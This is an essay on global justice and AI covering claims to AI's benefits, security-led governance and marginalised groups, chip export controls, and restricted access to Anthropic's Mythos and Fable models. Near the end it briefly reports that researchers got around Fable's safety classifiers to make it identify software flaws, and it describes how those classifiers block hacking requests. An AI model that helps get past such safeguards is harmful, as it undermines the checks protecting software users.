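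He adds that nobody can say what equal opportunity between countries would mean. If Icelanders have better schools and the Portuguese have better beaches, the question of who is better off may have no answer. And if the world kept restoring equality between nations, their own choices would make little difference to them. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) describes a related worry in his later work, that equality would burden the most productive countries and weaken every country's incentive to take responsibility for itself.

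Defenders of global equality have answered him. *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) disputes his points about arbitrariness and measurement, and argues that his own theory shows too little concern for the world's worse-off. Barry and Valentini examine a series of criticisms like his and conclude that they do not refute global egalitarianism, individually or together.

The Central Claim can be true even if Miller is right, because most of his objections are to equality, which it doesn't require. He thinks justice requires respecting basic human rights everywhere, not exploiting vulnerable communities, and giving every community a chance to govern itself and achieve social justice. The last requirement could apply to AI, because a country that ran its courts and tax office on a foreign company's model, and could lose access overnight, would have less control over its own affairs. Miller's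 arguments do weaken the idea that bad luck by itself creates a moral claim.

### The tree of knowledge

Every new technology builds on knowledge that people have accumulated over millennia and depends on work going on now in schools, laboratories, power stations and mines. People who profit from a shared enterprise should give something back to those who contribute to it. AI developers profit enormously from this one, so they should return material benefits to the world. On this argument, the duty falls on the developers themselves and doesn't end when basic needs are met.

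The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, argued that people don't normally have to pay for public benefits they didn't seek. If a neighbour plays music in the street and a passer-by enjoys it, the neighbour can't charge them for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer this well by arguing that AI developers, unlike the passer-by, set out to use public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

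It is harder to show that *everyone* contributes, including small children and fishers on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so the best practical option is to share the benefits with everyone. They also mention an older idea, found in Thomas Paine, that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone, which would give even the islanders a claim to the minerals used in chips.

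Some people have contributed more to AI than others. A programmer who spent years answering questions online in English has given AI developers far more to work with than a farmer whose language hardly appears on the internet. If people earn a claim to the benefits by contributing, that claim is weakest for some of the poorest people.

### A world economy with rules

Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, holds that everyone in the world has a duty to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, but that economic justice applies only among members of the same state. A state forces its members to obey its laws and makes those laws in their name, so they, unlike foreigners, can demand to know why the laws leave some of them worse off. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), Nagel thinks a state can turn away a migrant or tax a foreign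 trader's goods without justifying the inequality to them, as long as it respects their human rights. By this reasoning, if an American order cut off a user in Dhaka from a model, the user could complain only if losing it violated those rights.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from global economic institutions is partly a response to views like this. They argue that the world economy resembles a state in the relevant ways: it involves cooperation on a huge scale, its rules are backed by sanctions, and it shapes people's lives whether or not they agreed to it. On their account, such a system should meet standards of justice but currently fails to, since 650 million people go hungry while trade rules often protect industries in rich countries and destabilise those in poor ones. They conclude that those who benefit from an unjust system and can improve it should help to do so, and that advanced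 technology is one of the strongest means available.

The main question is whether the likeness is close enough. Brian Barry thought trade didn't create obligations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his argument that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, yet nobody thinks they formed a single cooperative enterprise. But trade today, unlike prehistoric trade, has courts and treaties, and a government can tell a factory on another continent whom to supply with chips.

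Nagel's dividing line is also open to doubt. The Pomona notes record a puzzle raised in class: people in a dictatorship are less responsible for its laws than people in a democracy, so his theory seems, perversely, to give them a weaker case for equality. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, challenge the view that global justice requires a global state. One can hold, as they do, that countries owe one another more than emergency relief but less than citizens owe each other.

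John Rawls, whose theory of justice is central to much of this debate, thought that a country's prosperity depends mainly on its own political culture and institutions. If so, reforming world trade would help poor countries less than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect. Rawls accepted a duty to help societies in difficulty, but only until they could run themselves decently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh stress outside causes, including the international practice of letting whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. Both kinds of cause probably matter, in proportions that vary by country.

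If justice requires only that everyone have enough, this argument gives people a claim to enough of the benefits to meet their basic needs. They can claim more if justice requires fair shares of the world's wealth. The duty to meet this claim falls first on rich states and then on others who have profited, including technology companies.

Nagel, Miller and Rawls all accept some duty towards people in severe need, though they agree on little else. This duty supports a claim to benefit from AI for the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day, although the three philosophers might prefer to meet that claim with food or medicine. The claim is much more open to dispute in a middle-income country where most people have enough to eat and go to school but receive almost nothing from the profits of AI. Their claim depends on the arguments about luck, knowledge and economic justice, or on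 the weaker argument from doing good.

### Inventors' rights and incentives

Nozick would have said that the Chamberlens wronged nobody. His theory starts from the claim that each person rightfully owns their own body and powers, which G. A. Cohen's *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985) calls the thesis of self-ownership. Under a condition adapted from John Locke, people can also come to own other things, but only if taking them does not leave others worse off than if they had remained free to use them. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the chemicals are still available to everyone else and patients would have had no drug without him.

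Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that an exclusive right over an invention restricts everyone else, and that it is hard to see how one person's work could bind them all without their agreement, especially when others helped or have claims of their own. In a dissertation, Binns also doubts that natural property rights justify patents, because inventors don't always meet Locke's conditions.

Nozick's rules are less generous to inventors than they first appear. He thought that anyone who independently invents the same thing must be free to use and sell it, as Palfijn was with his forceps. He also wanted patents to expire after roughly the time someone else would have taken to make the discovery. By this rule, the short lag between closed and open AI models would suggest a very short patent. The lag is only a rough guide, since developers who are catching up learn some things from the leaders instead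 of discovering them independently.

There is also a practical worry that investors will stop paying for new models if companies have to give away what they build. Article 27 protects the "moral and material interests" of authors alongside everyone's right to share in science. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that patents encourage research, but adds that private investors neglect diseases that aren't profitable to treat and that high prices keep essential medicines from the poor. It suggests, among other measures, rewarding successful inventions directly so that inventors' income doesn't depend on later sales.

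The harm to incentives depends on what a company has to share. It loses little revenue by offering a cheap version to people who could never have afforded a subscription, provided that its paying customers can't switch to that version. It may lose a great deal if it has to publish its model's weights, because competitors can then sell the same service.

### When the benefit is dangerous

Suppose a company trains a model that can examine a sample of diseased wheat and design a resistant variety within a week. If farmers everywhere planted the new seeds, 100,000 fewer people would die of hunger each year. The model can also design a blight. Each year one user in a million would do so, and the resulting famine would kill 500,000 people.

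If two million people can use the model, the company should expect two attacks and a million deaths a year, ten times the number of lives saved. Hungry people would be among the first to die, so even those with the strongest claim to the benefits would have good reason to oppose open release. If only 10,000 staff at licensed laboratories can use it, the chance of an attack in any year falls to about one in a hundred and the expected deaths fall to 5,000, even if the staff are no more trustworthy than anyone else. The laboratories send seeds to whoever needs them, so the model still saves 100,000 lives.

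People still have a claim to benefit under this restriction, because that claim does not include a right to use the model themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that it may be necessary to restrict knowledge of technologies that can do both good and harm, but that developers can still provide products and services that improve people's lives. The danger may even strengthen the claim, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that people who bear a technology's risks may deserve compensation. Everyone who eats wheat bears the risk of a blight, including people who will never use the model.

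The company's government would find it harder to defend letting only its own farmers buy the seeds. It could not cite the danger of a blight, because nobody in this example can make one from the seeds, and hungry people elsewhere would have a serious complaint.

A government might license only domestic laboratories. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights holds that any limit on the right to science must have a basis in law and promote the general welfare, and that its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. If several measures would work, the government must choose the least restrictive. A laboratory in Nairobi with the same locks, staff checks and records as one in Ohio poses the same risk, so a ban based on nationality appears to fail this test. A security official could answer that inspectors can visit the Ohio laboratory at any time but have no powers in Kenya. That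 is a fair reason to start with domestic laboratories, but it no longer applies if Kenya invites the inspectors in.

The government might also withhold the model for a year while scientists build a system to detect new blights. This could be the right decision, but 100,000 people whom the seeds could have saved would die in that year. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts reductions in access only in exceptional circumstances and only for as long as necessary, and it requires states to ensure that disadvantaged people don't suffer disproportionately. A delay could meet this standard if it ended when the detection system worked, but not if officials renewed it every year without new evidence.

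Countries waiting during the delay should get help, such as shipments of grain. Even Nozick, who opposed most redistribution, thought that people who ban others from doing something risky must compensate them for the disadvantages of the ban. On his theory, a government that forbids a willing company to sell is imposing a ban and would seem to owe compensation, although a company that declines to sell owes nothing. The compensation would cover only the harm from the ban, not a general share of the wealth from AI.

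A government should also explain a restriction to the people it excludes. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants governments to make risks public so that society can openly debate whether to accept them. A full explanation of how the model designs a blight would help an attacker, but the government could describe the kind of harm it fears and show the details to an independent panel that includes scientists from the excluded countries. Outside scrutiny matters because the case for a restriction depends heavily on the estimate of risk. Without it, an official could justify closing even the licensed laboratories by putting the danger at one user in a thousand, and outsiders would have no way to check the figure.

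Safety should sometimes override the claim to a benefit. Suppose that anyone with one of the new seeds could use it to work out how to make a blight. No licence could allow the benefit while preventing the danger, so it might be right to withhold the seeds from everyone. People would still have a claim to other help, perhaps paid for from the company's income. They could also ask whether the company should have built the model at all, since they have no reason to accept a technology that endangers everyone without providing any food.

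## Whether security agendas push aside the protection of marginalised groups

People with a strong claim to the benefits of AI can still be harmed by it. A landlord's screening software may reject them because of their surnames, or a benefits office may wrongly mark them as frauds. Some critics argue that security-led governance leaves marginalised groups more exposed to harms like these. The argument has three premises:

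1. Governments have limited attention, money and authority to spend on AI, and they deal with security threats first.
2. They don't class discrimination and similar harms as security threats.
3. No other body takes up the harms that security officials leave out.

If all three are true, marginalised groups lose protection that they would otherwise have had.

Security concerns don't always reduce funding for the protection of marginalised groups, because fear can also increase the total budget. Suppose a government institute spends £2 million of its £10 million budget on testing models for discrimination. After a frightening cyberattack, parliament triples the budget, and the share for discrimination testing falls from a fifth to a tenth. The institute now spends £3 million on this testing, more than before, even though security dominates its agenda. Attention is harder to expand than money,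 since ministers have limited time. A law can also harm minorities directly if it lets security agencies ignore rules that bind everyone else.

### What the British institute set out to do

The best-documented case is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 to test advanced models. The founding plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), listed four likely areas for early tests: dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of effects on society were to cover biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", along with privacy, manipulation and harm to democracy. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers also promised to explore every risk, from bias and misinformation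 to humanity losing control of AI.

The AI Safety Institute began some of this work. It announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services.

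But the institute could do only part of the work of protecting marginalised groups. The department stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide which models companies could release, so someone else would have had to act on any bias its staff found.

### The change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. "It will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", he wrote. He added that his department was already dealing with those matters. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance,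 meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

| Area of work | Plan of November 2023 | Kyle's letter of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | One of four priorities | Central |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime in general | A new team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Still a concern |
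| Bias and discrimination | Part of the societal priority | Outside the institute's focus |
| Privacy, manipulation, effects on democracy | Part of the societal priority | Not mentioned |

Officials' accounts of the change are hard to reconcile. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", although the same press release ruled out a focus on bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". These statements could all be true if the institute had never given bias much attention, but then it had fallen short of its founding plan. The change took a commitment away from people who relied on that plan, but perhaps little actual testing.

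The best-known objection is that a narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some that the government had promised to tackle. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, made it in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and added that it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to deal with those harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms. Meyer had asked the government who would now monitor bias, and had received no answer when his article appeared.

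### Whether anyone else took up the work

Kyle's letter answered that question with two examples, but neither fully replaced the institute's work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had already chosen its four projects in 2024, in recruitment, finance, health care and higher education, so it added nothing new when the institute gave up the subject. The second example was assurance, and in September 2025 the department published a plan to help private firms that check AI systems for their customers. The plan may well help a hospital check whether its triage software works equally well for all its patients, but that is a different job from testing a frontier model for discrimination before millions of people use it.

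There is a good case for having someone other than the institute test models for bias. The institute's founding plan argued that only governments can test for threats to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university team needs no security clearance to test whether a model is biased in favour of male job applicants, and an expert on pathogens is poorly suited to that work. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators also have legal powers that the institute never had.

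Birtwistle pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain as a warning. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and their risk-scoring software counted foreign nationality against applicants. This case partly supports the other side, because the software was nothing like a frontier model and an institute that tests frontier models would never have examined it. A regulator with the power to inspect the tax office might have stopped it.

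The weakness in this division of labour is that an equality regulator may understand discrimination much better than the institute but may not see a model until its public release. The department noted in 2023 that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. By mid-2024, the institute had begun testing models before release. Ministers could cheaply address the regulator's lack of access by letting its staff run their own tests through the institute, which would not need to become expert in discrimination itself.

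The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to allow work on bias.

### Which harms count as security

Officials have some freedom to decide what counts as a security threat. Kyle included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are serious crimes but do not threaten the survival of the state. Many victims of both have little power, so the renamed institute does protect vulnerable people from criminals. However, it does not test whether software used by lenders or employers treats them unfairly.

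The way governments measure danger also affects which harms they notice. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for assuming that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to build it. President Biden's executive order defined the models of most concern partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. Officials can check that figure more easily than they can measure a user's intentions. But small systems can be dangerous too. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia processor.

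Police face-recognition software can also fall far below the threshold. Gupta and Reddie argue that people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face immediate risks from imported surveillance tools, including excessive policing, exclusion by biometric systems and the suppression of dissent. They cite earlier research but do not measure how common these harms are. Their point about classification does not depend on such figures, because a rule that covers only very large models will exclude a small one that misidentifies protesters.

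Classing discrimination as a security threat would be a risky remedy, for the reasons Wæver gave. For example, a government that already regards migrants as a threat would be poorly suited to investigate how its software treats them.

### Changes in Washington and exemptions in Brussels

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on the risks of AI, currently the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from the framework. NIST says a revision is in progress, but the published version still recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they look for risks. This affects protection indirectly, by influencing who looks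 for the risks. For example, a team with a deaf member is more likely to notice that deaf people can't use a voice-operated benefits service.

The plan doesn't list bias among its deletions, and the framework separately names fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a quality of trustworthy AI. A revision could therefore remove the passages on diversity and keep the advice on discrimination. Companies could also continue using the old advice, since it is voluntary. The deletions are poor evidence that security agendas push aside the protection of marginalised groups. The Trump administration opposes diversity programmes in general, even where nobody has mentioned security, so it would probably have wanted these changes without a security agenda.

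The EU's AI Act is a clearer example of security limiting protection. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion has been in force since February 2025 and is based on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. It means an intelligence agency could use software to watch worshippers at a mosque without meeting the standards the Act sets for police using the same software to investigate burglaries. The agency would still be subject to national courts and human rights law, but people rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about.

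Migration has no blanket exemption. The Act classes software as high-risk if officials use it to help examine asylum claims or to judge whether a traveller is a security risk, and its makers must test it and keep records. Several provisions then weaken these protections:

- Authorities register such systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
- The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, but national law can waive this for border control and asylum.
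- The Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not extend to borders.
- The EU's large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in use before August 2027.

The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, which would leave asylum seekers without these protections for up to 16 more months. The Commission proposed the delay mainly to give companies and regulators time to prepare, not for security reasons.

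The Act also counts against the broadest version of the displacement argument, because European legislators used it to address both systemic risks from the most capable models and discrimination in hiring, credit and public benefits.

### How far security was the cause

British ministers put bias outside the institute's focus and presented the decision as part of a turn towards security, but the record doesn't show that security concerns caused the change. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, from 2023, had already stated that existing international forums were the best place to deal with bias and discrimination. Kyle's decision brought the institute closer to this division of labour, which an earlier government had favoured.

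Two other explanations are plausible. Kyle wanted AI to increase economic growth, and he announced the new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's technology in public services. Meyer suggests that Britain was also moving closer to the Trump administration. That week, both countries declined to sign an AI declaration at a summit in Paris, and many observers thought its references to inclusive AI had put the Americans off. The British government instead said it had refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Meyer's explanation fits the timing, but he had no statement from a minister to confirm it.

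These explanations could all be partly right. The number of staff testing models for bias before and after February 2025 would show how much work the institute gave up, but neither the press release nor Kyle's letter includes it. The effect on marginalised groups is even harder to establish, because that would require identifying cases where, if its remit had stayed the same, the institute would probably have found a harm and someone would have acted on it.

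The cause is clearer with the European exemption, because national security is the legal reason the Act's protections don't apply. The number of people this has harmed is uncertain, partly because the agencies concerned work in secret.

### When marginalised people are the targets

Security policy can harm marginalised people by subjecting them to too much scrutiny, as well as by neglecting them. Police, border guards and benefit investigators use AI to look for threats, often among migrants, minorities and the poor. More money for security could therefore make these groups worse off even if funding for work against discrimination is not cut.

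Suppose a border agency uses AI to analyse interviews with 100,000 travellers, 20 of whom are dangerous. The system catches 18 of them, which the agency considers a success. The system also wrongly flags 1% of innocent people who speak widely used languages and 5% of those who speak one neglected language, because the developers had few recordings of it. If a tenth of the travellers speak that language, and the agency detains everyone flagged, it will detain about 500 innocent speakers of the neglected language and 900 other innocent travellers. Speakers of that language will therefore suffer more than a third of the wrongful detentions.

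The system would score highly on an evaluation that measured only how many dangerous people it caught. Testing for discrimination would reveal the problem, and the agency could fix some of it without letting more dangerous people through, for instance by having a human interpreter review each alert. Fewer mistakes would also save officers' time. Protection from attack and from discrimination often support each other in this way, but not always. If interpreters were scarce and slow, the agency might have to choose between long queues and more mistakes.

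### How many errors are acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military AI is weakening the standards that should limit such mistakes. It begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

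Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. One adds up the total, so disabling one person for a year is as bad as disabling 365 people for a day each. The other treats the single person's year as worse because the harm is concentrated on one person. He thought that autocracies and armies gave too much weight to the total, and that democracies used a mixture of the two. The distinction matters for minorities because a small group can suffer a great deal without changing the total much.

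Safety engineers express accepted risks as numbers. In one common scheme, a system at the lowest safety level may fail between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than one in 10,000. If an air force needed software to halt 1,000 air strikes because civilians were present, the software would fail between 10 and 100 times at the lowest level and probably never at the highest.

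Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies test a model's general abilities instead of showing that it is safe for a specific use. The companies still borrow terms such as "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific place. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test could certify vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China makes the looser approach seem acceptable, so technologists end up deciding how many deaths to tolerate. They criticise the British institute's capability tests on similar grounds.

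They are right that a general test cannot show that a model is fit to choose targets. They are less convincing, especially since the Hugging Face incident, when they dismiss concerns about AI's own capabilities as speculative. Governments need general tests as well as tests for specific uses, because testers can't wait for somebody to specify a use if a model can help design a pathogen.

Their paper concerns civilians and military personnel, not marginalised groups in particular. It seems reasonable to extend its argument to those groups, because the people who live near foreign air strikes and checkpoints are often poor and cannot vote in the country that sets the acceptable error rate. However, the paper includes no casualty counts to test this inference.

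### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over who sets limits on military AI reached the American courts in 2026. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those limits, and it refused two days later.

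Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, although such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

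The Pentagon answered that elected governments should make military decisions. Common Dreams quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government first punished Anthropic.

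Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

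The dispute supports the premise about authority, because a government used a security power against a company that wanted to limit surveillance. It doesn't show that the Pentagon had used AI against any marginalised group or planned to. Anthropic's limits would have protected some people better than others. Amodei objected to domestic surveillance but supported lawful intelligence work abroad, so the limits would not have protected a journalist in Dhaka. Protection for an asylum seeker in Texas might have depended on whether the contract covered everyone in the country or only "Americans".

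The Pentagon's objection on democratic grounds is reasonable, because Anthropic is unelected, but it is also a reason for Congress to set the limits. Amodei argued that mass surveillance is partly legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. A statute would protect people who fear surveillance better than a contract clause, because a company can drop the clause and a government can avoid it by choosing another supplier.

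### What poor people gain from security

Cyberattacks and fraud often hurt poor people most. A wealthy family can pay for a private doctor if hackers shut down the public hospital, and it can survive the loss of a month's savings. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and demanded a ransom. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. AI that helps attackers could make such incidents more common, so an institute that finds and reports AI systems' ability to do this may protect poor people in countries it has never consulted.

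Wiaterek and her colleagues also argue that safety and security help poorer countries adopt new technology. Their main example of success is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which people trusted partly because it had strong security and institutional backing. Their main example of failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame such failures on neglect of local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or a vulnerable site. A few selected examples can't show how much security contributes to growth, and M-PESA was also cheap and convenient. But people are unlikely to put their wages into a payment system if they expect the money to be stolen.

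This reply supports a broader agenda than Kyle's. Wiaterek and her colleagues define AI safety to include bias and disruption to jobs as well as catastrophic misuse, and they want countries to test for the dangers most common locally. By that standard, a Kenyan bank that bought a lending model would need to check both whether hackers could break into it and whether it rejected reliable borrowers because they wrote in Swahili.

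## Restricting who may use powerful models and chips

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic shared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with only about 50 organisations. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a Kenyan bank that wanted to check its own software for weaknesses could not buy the best tool for doing so. This was a form of tiered access, in which different users or countries get different levels of AI capability. Companies create tiers by vetting their customers, and governments create them by ordering developers to shut some users out or by controlling the chips that models run on.

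### Export controls on chips

The United States has tightened its controls on AI chips in stages since October 2022, mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models. To export a controlled chip, a seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Since November 2023 the requirement has covered any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. BIS confirmed this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

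In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Other countries, including India, Switzerland and most of Africa, could each buy up to roughly 50,000 leading Nvidia chips by the end of 2027, and more if the buyers met security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places willing to accept safety and security measures.

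Most companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against it. The administration promised a replacement, and for the next 18 months exporters had to guess which parts of the old rule still mattered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies stayed in force throughout. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China itself. According to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now judges each application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse.

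The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains that the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and adds two main restrictions.

A Chinese company that can't buy chips can often rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that they know provides "significant" compute to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a company needs to train a frontier model.

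The other restriction adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 610 million people. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule gives no reason for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian trading hubs. It suggests that the reason is a data centre that the Chinese-founded company TikTok has planned in the port of Pecém.

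BIS can still approve sales under the licence requirement, and nobody can yet know how often it will refuse. But the rule treats buyers in the same city differently. American companies that qualify for an exclusion can receive chips in Brazil without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale, whereas a Brazilian university has to apply for one. Brazilians may therefore lose little access to AI, since they can rent chips from an American cloud company, but they will find it harder to own chips themselves.

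They also had no say in the rule before it took effect, because BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", without first taking public comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to its press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, drafted the rule.

### From Project Glasswing to the June order

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use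 and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That day, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, once each met its security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

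A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests about hacking. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too. Someone who gets slightly past the limit will therefore usually reach only harmless material, but honest programmers sometimes get refusals.

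On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered that foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, be barred from both models. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government had seen a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere, at least for this bypass. Still, officials couldn't have known on 12 June how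 narrow the bypass was, and a temporary halt while they found out is easier to defend than applying it by nationality.

American users regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, over 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* quotes a letter from Lutnick that credited the talks with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with officials on when its international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

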